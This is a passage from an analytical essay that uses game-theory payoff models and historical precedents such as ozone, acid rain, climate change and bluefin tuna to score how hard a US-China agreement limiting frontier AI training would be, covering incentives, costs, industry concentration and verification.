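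West Germany opposed strict limits until 1982, when reports of dying forests at home changed its mind. It then ordered its large power stations to cut emissions before any international rule required it. Restraint therefore benefited some of the main parties even without cuts by others, so acid rain gets a 2. Britain may have had nothing to gain even from a joint cut, but that concerns unequal costs, which belong under the next dimension.

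### Adding a disaster and a rival

The formula needs two changes for AI. Going ahead is less attractive because a disaster from an uncontrolled system would harm its builder as well as everyone else. But holding back is more dangerous, since a rival that succeeds could gain power over the party that held back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, uses a small model to show that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger is low enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building AI, whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither built it. Many people in the AI debate believe that the rivalry alone decides whether restraint benefits each side. The essay quotes a prominent example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that the incentive to race for a decisive advantage would make any arms control agreement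 extremely unstable, and called climate change a dramatically easier problem.

Two states each decide whether to build a very powerful AI system. Four quantities matter:

- W is what a state gains by building a safe system before its rival.
- L is what a state loses if the rival does so.
- D is the harm that each state suffers in a disaster.
- p is the chance that the first such system causes a disaster.

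If neither state builds, both get 0. A state that builds alone gets W with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so on average it gets (1 − p)W − pD. If only the rival builds, the state gets −(1 − p)L − pD on average. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

The table below shows payoffs for one state, "us", with W and L both set to 10 and D set to 90. The numbers are invented, and the last row departs from the essay's main model.

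| Chance of disaster | Neither builds | Only we build | Only the rival builds | Both build | Does restraint pay for us? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, however many build | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Never, whatever the rival does |
| 20%, however many build | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Only if the rival also holds back |
| 20% if one builds, 30% if both do | 0 | −10 | −26 | −27 | Regardless of what the rival does |

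The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Building gives a state 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −4.5 instead of −14 if its rival builds. Both states prefer mutual restraint (0) to both building (−4.5), but neither will keep holding back without some penalty for cheating.

In the second row, a state that could build alone wouldn't want to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both do best by hunting the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the other to help will hunt a rabbit instead. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes competition between the United States and China in the same terms and counts preventing dangerous mistakes as one of the benefits of cooperating.

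The switch from the first row to the second comes where building alone stops paying, which is at

p = W / (W + D)

The switch to restraint comes at a 10 percent chance of disaster if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 percent if it is only as bad as winning is good. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash is right if a disaster is no worse than winning is good, which few people would accept.

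The third row needs the extra assumption that a second builder adds danger. In the essay's main model it adds none, because the first system to arrive determines the outcome, so a state whose rival is already building might as well build too. But two hurried projects could easily be more dangerous than one, because both cut corners or because even the system that arrives second can escape control. With the values in the table, if a second builder raises the chance of disaster from 20 percent to more than about 29 percent, a state does better to hold back whatever its rival does. That would match the American position on ozone. Neither government has said publicly that it sees the problem this way.

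### When mutual restraint is rational

Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In every row of the table, both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. But each state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on the row.

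In the second row, Martin and Kelly's conclusion holds if each side trusts the other enough. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, puts the condition well: restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. The payoffs show how much is enough. Let q be the chance that the rival keeps the agreement. If it does, holding back saves us 10 compared with building (0 instead of −10). If it doesn't, holding back costs us 8 (−26 instead of −18). So restraint pays if

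10q > 8(1 − q)

which requires q to be above 44 percent. If the chance of disaster is 12 percent instead of 20, q has to be above 81 percent. Close to the 10 percent switch, a state needs to be almost certain of its rival.

Fear of losing also matters, because the size of L affects how much trust a state needs, although *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that it doesn't affect where the switch comes. If the loss is 30 instead of 10, the 44 percent in the example becomes 62 percent. A government that expects to be crushed if it loses may therefore refuse an agreement it would sincerely like to keep.

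Wagman would have the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which development steps must slow down or stop when those signs appear. She prefers this to negotiating a permanent speed limit. The danger is easier to believe near a warning sign, so more of the negotiation would fall under the second row than the first.

In the first row, mutual restraint is still good for both parties, but only the threat of a future penalty can sustain it. The usual penalty is that cooperation ends if anyone cheats. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* why this threat is weaker for AI than for most problems. They study the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most or all economic and military tasks. A state that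 cheats and reaches AGI may never have to face another round, whereas a fishing state that cheats this year has to face the others next year.

In their model, each country develops AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than half. For a single decision, mutual baseline development is stable only if

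(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is a country's average gain from secretly accelerating. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, that gain is 24. If c is 30, the countries are in a stag hunt. If c is 15, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where accelerating brings a net gain of 9.

Now let the countries decide again and again until AGI arrives, and let h be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round. While they wait, each earns C per round if both stay at baseline, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, mutual baseline is stable when

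((1 − h)/h) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With the net gain of 9, C has to exceed F by more than 1 if the chance of AGI each round is 10 percent, and by more than 9 if it is 50 percent. So the nearer AGI seems, the more the countries must earn from going slowly in the meantime. AI companies now win customers by having the best model, which suggests that F is larger than C. If so, the condition fails at any h as long as the country gains on balance from accelerating.

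Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which any cheating starts a permanent race. Cooperation can then last if AGI is unlikely in each round and both countries earn more when both go slowly than when both race. That is more plausible, since a race is expensive. But the punishment works only if somebody notices the cheating.

### How much advantage a speed limit costs

Amodei claims that a speed limit gives up little strategic advantage. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, this means that x, the chance that a country that slows down a little is still first, is close to one half. If x is 45 percent, a rival that cheats gains only (0.5 − 0.45) × 80, or 4, and a fairly small shared danger is enough to deter it. If x falls to 10 percent, the rival gains 32.

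Which figure is more accurate depends on how long the difference in speed lasts, because progress builds on itself. Suppose AI capability doubles every three months at full speed and every six months under a limit. A party that cheats is ahead by a factor of two after six months and a factor of sixteen after two years. These rates are made up, but the lead will grow in roughly this way whenever AI speeds up AI research.

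A short delay would slow AI progress only slightly, by Lifland's estimates. He expects that if new models had to wait 60 to 90 days before working on their successors, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide ranges from his group's model. They support Amodei's view that a short delay would set developers back little, but they also make a large gain in safety hard to believe in, at least if Lifland is right that the safety work needs many years.

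Amodei's claim that the losses are small is fair for a mild speed limit, but it doesn't hold for the case to score here, a limit on training that lasts several years. He doesn't claim that the losses from a deep slowdown would be small. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), reports his warning that China could gain a geopolitical advantage if the United States severely limited itself and China didn't follow. It also quotes him telling CBS that everyone has an incentive to get ahead and that the military advantage of doing so is too large. He said he didn't know whether a common speed limit was possible, but that the parties should try.

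### Whether the governments want restraint at all

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, written before the events of 2026, policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates wrongly treat international AI rules as a coordination problem. They assume that some clever arrangement could satisfy everyone's interests. He thinks no large AI power has a real incentive to seek an arrangement that the others could accept. The United States in particular doesn't need much from anyone, because most frontier models come from American companies and Washington could restrain them through its own laws if it wanted to.

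He adds that governments disagree widely about how important AI is and keep changing their minds. Negotiators may start with deepfakes or jobs, and then their presidents may realize halfway through that AI is a matter of military power, which makes every compromise reached so far lose its value. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as technical consumer legislation and nearly failed once AI became politically important.

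The payoffs can produce the situation that Leicht describes. Keep W and L at 10 and D at 90, but let the United States have a 75 percent chance of winning a race. At a 3 percent chance of disaster, a race is worth about +2 to the United States and about −8 to China. The United States would turn down a limit even if a perfect inspector could guarantee that China would obey it. Game theorists call this deadlock when it applies to both sides. For the American side, the same numbers give three zones:

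- Below a danger of about 5 percent, the United States prefers a race to a mutual limit.
- Between about 5 and 10 percent, it prefers a mutual limit but would gain by cheating.
- Above 10 percent, it would keep to a limit if it trusted China to do the same.

Leicht's objection is therefore correct for a government that thinks it is winning and sees little danger. American leaders spoke in similar terms in September 2026. Asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump answered that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way (Chen 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted the companies held accountable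 but also thought it important to stay ahead.

Leicht says he is no China expert and leaves China's motives aside. The model suggests that the country that is behind should want a limit more, because it expects to lose the race. Chinese experts in Chen's article do say that no winner can escape the risks of AI. But Chen's and Qi's articles both come from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and a government gives up nothing by calling for cooperation while its rival is refusing. The experts Qi quotes also see the American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China, so the Chinese side may not believe that a proposed limit would be fair.

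Events since Leicht's essay have weakened his case somewhat. By mid-September, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But Leicht expected governments to cooperate only after something had gone wrong, and then only on narrow matters. The dialogue and incident channel that came in the months after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident are close to what he predicted.

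His own historical example also shows that such a refusal doesn't have to last. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War, despite sensible arguments against it. The great powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, once Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. In the model's terms, the payoffs changed, which made possible a deal that diplomats could not have negotiated earlier.

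### Falling behind a rival

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own result, but rivals also care about relative gains, meaning who gains more. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that this concern can stop states from cooperating even when both would be better off, because a partner that gains more may later use its advantage to threaten the other.

Suppose a state subtracts a fraction r of its rival's payoff from its own, and a deal to limit frontier AI is worth 10 to the United States and 6 to China. If r is 0.5, China values the deal at 6 − 5 = 1 and accepts. If r is 0.8, China values it at 6 − 8 = −2 and refuses, even though the deal would have made it safer and richer.

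Relative gains do something worse to the AI calculation, because they make a shared disaster count for less. If both countries lose 90 and r is 0.5, each feels a loss of only 45, since its rival has suffered too. Meanwhile a victory is worth 15 instead of 10, because the rival's defeat is now a benefit in itself. The danger at which a state stops wanting to build alone rises from 10 percent to

15 / (15 + 45) = 25 percent

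A state with r = 1 would ignore a disaster that hurt both sides equally. Presumably no government is that indifferent to its own survival, but the example shows why a danger to all humanity may influence two rivals less than outsiders expect.

Concern about relative gains also reduces the benefit of having few parties. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most between two states and matter less as more join, because a state that forgoes gains to hold back one rival falls behind the others. A US-China limit has the advantage of involving only two parties, but that is also where relative gains matter most.

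Relative position also affects which limit each side could accept. Amodei wants American companies to stay ahead while everyone slows down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. An earlier Lawfare article argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the race for a powerful military technology is. This holds in the model. With even odds and equal stakes, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race at any danger above zero, but a leader with a 75 percent chance of winning is unwilling to accept restraint. If China keeps catching up, the United States may find a limit more attractive for that reason alone.

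Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Countries that gave up a weapon could usually rely on another, but it isn't obvious what could replace frontier AI. This is only moderate evidence because there are few cases of any kind, but it fits a problem in which the fear of falling behind usually prevents restraint.

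### The five scores

| Problem | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2 | Cuts paid for the United States alone, but the European Community wasn't convinced. |
| Acid rain | 2 | Much of the sulphur fell at home, and West Germany cut its emissions for its own sake. |
| Climate change | 3 | The largest emitters each bore only a small part of the damage from their emissions. |
| Bluefin tuna | 3 | Boats from other countries could catch whatever one country spared. |
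| AI restraint | 4 (range 3 to 4) | All could gain from joint restraint, but a government that holds back alone fears falling behind a rival. |

AI scores 4 because of what the two governments appear to believe. American leaders treat the lead over China as something to protect, and nothing they have said suggests they would give up a decisive advantage if China stopped advancing. A government that thinks this way is in the first row of the table or below it.

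A careful reader could choose 3 by arguing that the governments privately see a greater danger than they admit. They would then be in a stag hunt, where neither wants to build if the other holds back. The anchors don't describe a stag hunt between rivals very well: the fear of falling behind fits a 4, but there is no temptation to cheat, which both 3 and 4 assume. A 3 seems a reasonable compromise. A 2 would require restraint to benefit at least one of the two countries even while the other raced ahead. That is possible if racing itself adds enough danger, but neither government has shown any sign of believing it does.

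If Leicht is right about Washington, even a 4 is too low. The anchors for 3 and 4 apply only if every main party gains from joint restraint, and the scale has no score for a problem that one party would prefer to leave unsolved.

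## Scoring cost asymmetry and concentration of gains: who pays and who profits?

Cost asymmetry is how much more a limit costs some states than others, including any lasting loss of position. It can be high even when every state that signs benefits. Concentration of gains is mostly about companies, and measures how few of them take the profits as long as there is no limit. A problem can score high on one and low on the other. Britain and Norway faced very different costs from limiting sulphur emissions, for example, although nobody was getting rich from sulphur.

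### Who paid in the four precedents

In 1986 developing countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs. Rich countries already had refrigerators, while China and India were only starting to equip their homes, and CFCs were the cheapest way to do it. A limit would make them pay more because of damage that other countries had mostly done. But refrigerant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost, and chemical companies could sell or license substitutes. Extra time, technology or a modest amount of money could make up the difference, so ozone gets a 2. The burden was uneven among rich countries too. European companies exported about a third of their CFCs and stood to lose those sales. But Europeans also still used a lot of CFCs in spray cans, where replacing them was cheap, and the Americans had already made that cut.

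Acid rain is closer to the case of the upstream factory and the downstream drinker. In 1980 Britain emitted about 4.9 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide and Norway about 140,000. A 30 percent cut would have meant some 1.5 million tonnes for Britain, about ten times Norway's total, and much of the benefit would have gone to Norwegian and Swedish lakes. The Scandinavians could have offered to pay for the cut, but Western governments had endorsed the polluter-pays principle, and a Swedish minister would have had trouble justifying payments to Britain to stop pollution that was killing Swedish fish. Poland relied on coal and had little hard currency to buy Western scrubbers.

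Acid rain narrowly gets a 3. British emissions had already fallen by more than a fifth by 1985, mainly because heavy industry was shrinking, so the rest of the cut would have cost less than the 1980 figures suggest. A coder who gives more weight to the sums of money than to the politics could give it a 2.

Both the costs and the politics of climate change suggest a high score. Around 2015, oil paid for roughly three quarters of the Saudi government's budget, and oil and gas paid for more than two fifths of Russia's. Small island states produce less than 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gases, and some may lose much of their land to the sea. In 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, but in 2015 they were still well short of that. At Paris, the United States insisted on a statement that the article on loss and damage gave no basis for liability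 or compensation.

The cost to an oil exporter scores a 3 because the exporter mostly loses income, which money can replace, even if nobody is willing to pay that much. Someone who thinks Russia's standing as a great power rests on its gas exports could defend a 4.

Bluefin tuna gets a 2. ICCAT's quota shares largely followed past catches, so a cut reduced most fleets' quotas by a similar percentage, and all of them could expect to regain some quota if the stock recovered. The burden fell hardest on owners who had recently borrowed to build large boats, mostly in the Mediterranean, and governments could pay them to scrap the boats. Japan's long-distance fleet had under a tenth of the eastern quota and could fish elsewhere. Turkey and some North African states had a more lasting complaint, because shares based on past catches favour whoever caught the most before the rules came in. China could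 object to a freeze on AI for the same reason.

### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier from 2023 to late 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

More recent figures measure the gap between the countries less directly. From January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in Epoch AI's index. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag suggests that the gap has narrowed. In cyber capabilities, where China's Z.ai makes the top open-weight model, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the lag at six to seven months.

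Other sources measure the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. These figures don't necessarily contradict Epoch AI's. If the best score on a test rises by half a point a month, a model that is 3 points behind is six months behind. Months are more useful to a negotiator because they indicate roughly how long the leader could pause before losing its lead. But these comparisons mostly cover released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap may be larger.

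The gap in computing power is much wider. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures ownership instead and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than that of any one of the top American cloud companies.

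China's real share is hard to know because the ownership figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or smuggle in. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total, but the estimate could be off by a factor of more than two in either direction. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds.

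### The November chip rule

The US government is trying to widen this gap. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been renting them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, while Trump was in Shenzhen with Xi, requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

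Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that the chips will end up in China.

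It is too early to measure the effect, but people at the companies expect delays. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's next flagship model was due in November and may now come out in early 2027 or later. The chip rule is only part of the reason, because American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

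In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, the research firm Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have six to seven times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use. If Washington strictly enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and stops exporting the H200, an advanced Nvidia chip, the ratio rises to 12. By 2030 it could be anywhere from five to 17, depending mainly on how many chips China can make. If Washington instead lets Chinese companies rent computing power from American cloud providers, the ratio falls to between three and five by 2030. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is something in between, because Trump's advisers disagree and Beijing can retaliate.

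### Why a freeze and a cap have different losers

Suppose that both countries improve their AI at the same speed and that China is seven months behind. Measure capability in months of progress at the current pace, and put the United States at 100 and China at 93. After two years, the results depend on the type of limit:

| Limit | United States | China | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
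| None | 124 | 117 | Still seven months |
| Freeze: each country stops where it is | 100 | 93 | China can't close the gap while the freeze lasts |
| Shared cap at the current American level | 100 | 100 | Gone after seven months |
| Half speed for both | 112 | 105 | The same in capability, but China needs 14 months to cover it |

A freeze favours the leader because it turns a temporary lead into a lasting one. A shared cap favours the follower, which keeps improving until it reaches the level where the leader had to stop. A speed limit is better for the leader than a cap. That may be one reason Amodei, who wants American companies to stay ahead, prefers it.

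The proposal scored here is a cap on the computation used to train any one model. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max later that year. A cap at Grok 4's level would have stopped American companies from training anything larger, while Alibaba could have scaled up thirtyfold before reaching it.

In practice the United States would probably keep some of its lead. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on computation doesn't pause AI development, because better data and algorithms still produce better models. Developers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and a country with seven times the computing power can run many more of them while keeping each one under the cap. It can also run many more copies of the finished model. When the cap ends,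 the country with more chips can quickly pull ahead again.

China's burden depends heavily on the chip rules. With enough chips, it would catch up under a cap. If the controls work, China will take much longer to reach the cap, and an agreement would add a legal limit to the physical one that Washington has already imposed. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many American China hawks link chip controls to a slowdown. They argue that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept a slowdown only if something also slows China down, and chip controls are the available tool. This argument gives Chinese experts more reason to see a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. The experts in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, think that the Americans who oppose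 a slowdown also want to contain China.

AI restraint gets a 3 for cost asymmetry, with a range of 3 to 4. The burdens are very unequal however the parties set the limit, and the obvious offer to China in return for restraint is access to chips, which Washington has just restricted further. The case for a 4 is that one side has to lose position. Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein think China would reject permanent second place, and many American politicians would reject giving up the lead. If both governments believe nothing could compensate them for the loss, a 4 is correct.

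But a cap of several years needn't cause a lasting loss for either side. The parties can set it somewhat above the current American level and adjust the chip rules so that the gap narrows without closing. Such a deal would be very difficult to negotiate, which corresponds to a score of 3. A full freeze at current levels would score 4.

### Who profited in the four precedents

A few companies made the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter of them, but they brought in only about $600 million a year, or about 2 percent of its revenue. The American industry's lobby group counted about 5,000 companies whose goods and services depended on CFCs, with sales of about $28 billion a year. Most of these companies didn't care what gas was in their refrigerators and foam as long as it worked. The profits that depended on CFCs in particular went mainly to the producers, so ozone gets a 3.

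Coal and oil companies, and the states that own some of them, take an outsized share of the gains from burning fossil fuels. In a 2014 study, Richard Heede traced nearly two thirds of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since the eighteenth century to 90 producers. But anyone who drives a car or heats a house also gains from cheap fuel. Climate change gets a 2 because the gains are widespread, even though governments regard energy as vital.

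Acid rain also gets a 2. One state-owned body, the Central Electricity Generating Board, ran nearly all the power stations in England and Wales and produced more than half of Britain's sulphur dioxide. It saved money by not installing scrubbers, but as a public utility it passed much of the saving on to its customers, so millions of households each gained a little.

The gains from bluefin went to boat owners in more than a dozen countries, to the farms that fattened the fish in cages and to the traders who sold it in Japan. The traders were the most concentrated group. By one widely repeated estimate, Mitsubishi handled around 40 percent of Japan's bluefin imports. But much of the money went to the many fleets that caught the fish, so this also scores a 2.

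### The money in frontier AI

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. By August the rate was $105 billion, according to Epoch AI. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as these two.

Ownership of the computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google's share was about a quarter, close to DuPont's share of CFCs.

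Revenue isn't the same as gain, though. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter but an operating loss of $567 million, according to its securities filing of 2 November, which Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing very quickly, and its investors and suppliers are counting on future profits.

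A limit on training would reduce some costs and let Anthropic keep selling its existing models. But its customers pay extra for a model that is better than the alternatives, and under a limit rivals would eventually catch up. Many of those rivals offer their models as free downloads. A limit lasting several years could therefore remove most of the advantage that is supposed to pay for the $895 billion. DuPont could afford to lose 2 percent of its revenue and expected to sell the substitutes, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell almost nothing but AI.

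Users also benefit from AI. If it makes offices and laboratories more productive, most of the gains may eventually go to users rather than developers, as happened with electricity. This is the best argument for a lower score. It is weaker for the next generation of models than for AI as a whole, because a limit on new training would let users keep the AI they already have.

### Strong opponents and a worried public

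The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a limit on AI would cost one company $10 billion and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $30 billion in total, but nobody would spend weeks lobbying for $100, while the company could sensibly spend billions to stop the limit.

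Public opinion on AI fits the first half of this pattern. In a poll that AP-NORC published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. The worry is common in both parties, but few people have organised around it.

The companies and their backers are better organised. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI regulation. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours. The industry can easily afford to spend far more.

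Companies can also go to officials directly. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau in charge of export controls. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed in late November, after the story became a scandal.

The public does act when the costs are local. About two thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, according to a poll cited in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), and many blame the AI companies for their electricity bills. Local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Olson's argument explains this too, since a data centre matters a lot to the few thousand people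 who live next to it. But these protests only slow construction in the United States. They could make a mutual limit more attractive to Washington or add to its fear of falling behind.

### The same concentration, read the other way

So far, the few companies that gain the most have been strong opponents of limits. But a limit on a few companies is also easier to put into practice, because the government knows whom to regulate and can meet with all the important companies together. It may even be able to compensate them.

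DuPont, the standard example, argued against limits on CFCs for years, then came out in favour of an international limit in September 1986. It had reason to fear a purely American law that would restrict it but not its European competitors. It also said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Because DuPont was so large, its change of position removed much of the American opposition at once. No single fishing company or coal mine could have removed as much of the opposition to protecting bluefin or the climate.

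The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 look a little like this. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes them as a rare moment of agreement between competing labs, though he also sees other forces pushing for acceleration. Like DuPont, the companies wanted rules that would apply to their competitors. The important difference is that DuPont had another product to sell. An AI company that supports a mild speed limit keeps its lead and its customers, so its support is weak evidence of how it would react to a cap lasting several years. Finke expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to work hard to meet whatever conditions would relax a limit, whether or not the danger has passed.

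Concentration is also lower in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Beijing would have to restrain more companies than Washington, although it has more power over them, and chip shortages mean only a few could come near a high cap.

Under this second reading, the score depends on how many companies or people a limit would have to bind: up to ten is a 1, dozens a 2, hundreds or thousands a 3, and millions a 4. The last column below gives these scores, with the regular scores next to them.

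| Problem | Cost asymmetry | Concentration of gains | Second reading: how many to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Acid rain | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Bluefin tuna | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Climate change | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| AI restraint | 3 (range 3 to 4) | 4 (range 3 to 4) | 2 (range 1 to 2) |

AI restraint is the hardest of the five problems on the first reading and ties with ozone as the easiest on the second. The anchors use the first reading, which also seems more relevant for now because the companies' influence matters most before there is an agreement. Using the second reading as the main score would count the ease of watching a few companies twice, since it also counts under verifiability.

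AI gets a 4 only because the anchor refers to national power. Without that reference, it would get a 3, the same as ozone. American policy fits the description. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the government calls the United States the global leader in this technology and presents the chip rule as a matter of national security. No government ever described refrigerants that way. A reader who thinks that most of the gains from new models will go to their users could still defend a 3.

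## Scoring verifiability: would cheating be seen in time?

Two governments that distrust each other can get the confidence Wagman asks for only by checking each other's compliance, and they have to detect cheating before the cheater benefits from it.

### How much delay an agreement can bear

Suppose a party that secretly breaks an agreement gains g a month, and the others need m months to find out. They do find out with probability s, and then impose a penalty worth K. On average, cheating pays if

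g × m > s × K

This slightly understates the temptation to cheat, because a party that is never caught keeps gaining after month m. Rearranging the formula shows that the longest delay that still deters cheating is sK/g months.

The best-known violation of the Montreal Protocol took years to detect. In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was declining in the atmosphere only half as fast as before. Somebody had been releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. A year later, a group led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back.

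If the banned gas saved foam makers $1,000 a tonne (an invented figure), they gained about $13 million a year, or $65 million over the five or so years before anyone noticed. With a 90 percent chance of detection, a penalty of about $72 million would have deterred them. The Chinese government had far more than that at stake in its trade and reputation, so it had a reason to comply even if detection took five years. But the savings went to small factories, which apparently didn't expect to be caught.

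For AI, suppose each month of a secret training programme is worth $10 billion to a government, and the penalty, through sanctions and the loss of imported chips, for instance, would cost it $100 billion. With the same 90 percent chance of detection, the longest tolerable delay in detecting it is nine months. If the monthly gain doubles every three months because AI speeds up AI research, the total gain passes $90 billion in the sixth month. These figures are also invented, but they show why a delay that was harmless for CFCs could ruin an AI agreement. If cheating wins the race outright, K is zero, and it no longer matters whether the others find out.

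Only s and m count towards the verifiability score.

### Monitoring in the four precedents

The scores here are for what the tools available at the time could have shown, whether or not a treaty already provided for them.

By 1985, a network of stations from Ireland to Tasmania had been measuring CFC-11 in the air for seven years, and the main Western producers were reporting their output to an industry survey. The air measurements gave a world total but couldn't show which country was responsible for the emissions. An illegal 13,000 tonnes would have been hard to notice when the world was releasing several hundred thousand tonnes of CFC-11 a year. But a country that ignored the halving required by the Montreal Protocol would have had to keep large, well-known factories running, and its reported figures wouldn't have matched its trade and the air measurements. Ozone therefore gets a 2. The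 five-year delay in detecting illegal CFC-11 emissions would suggest a 3, but it isn't counted because it happened three decades later.

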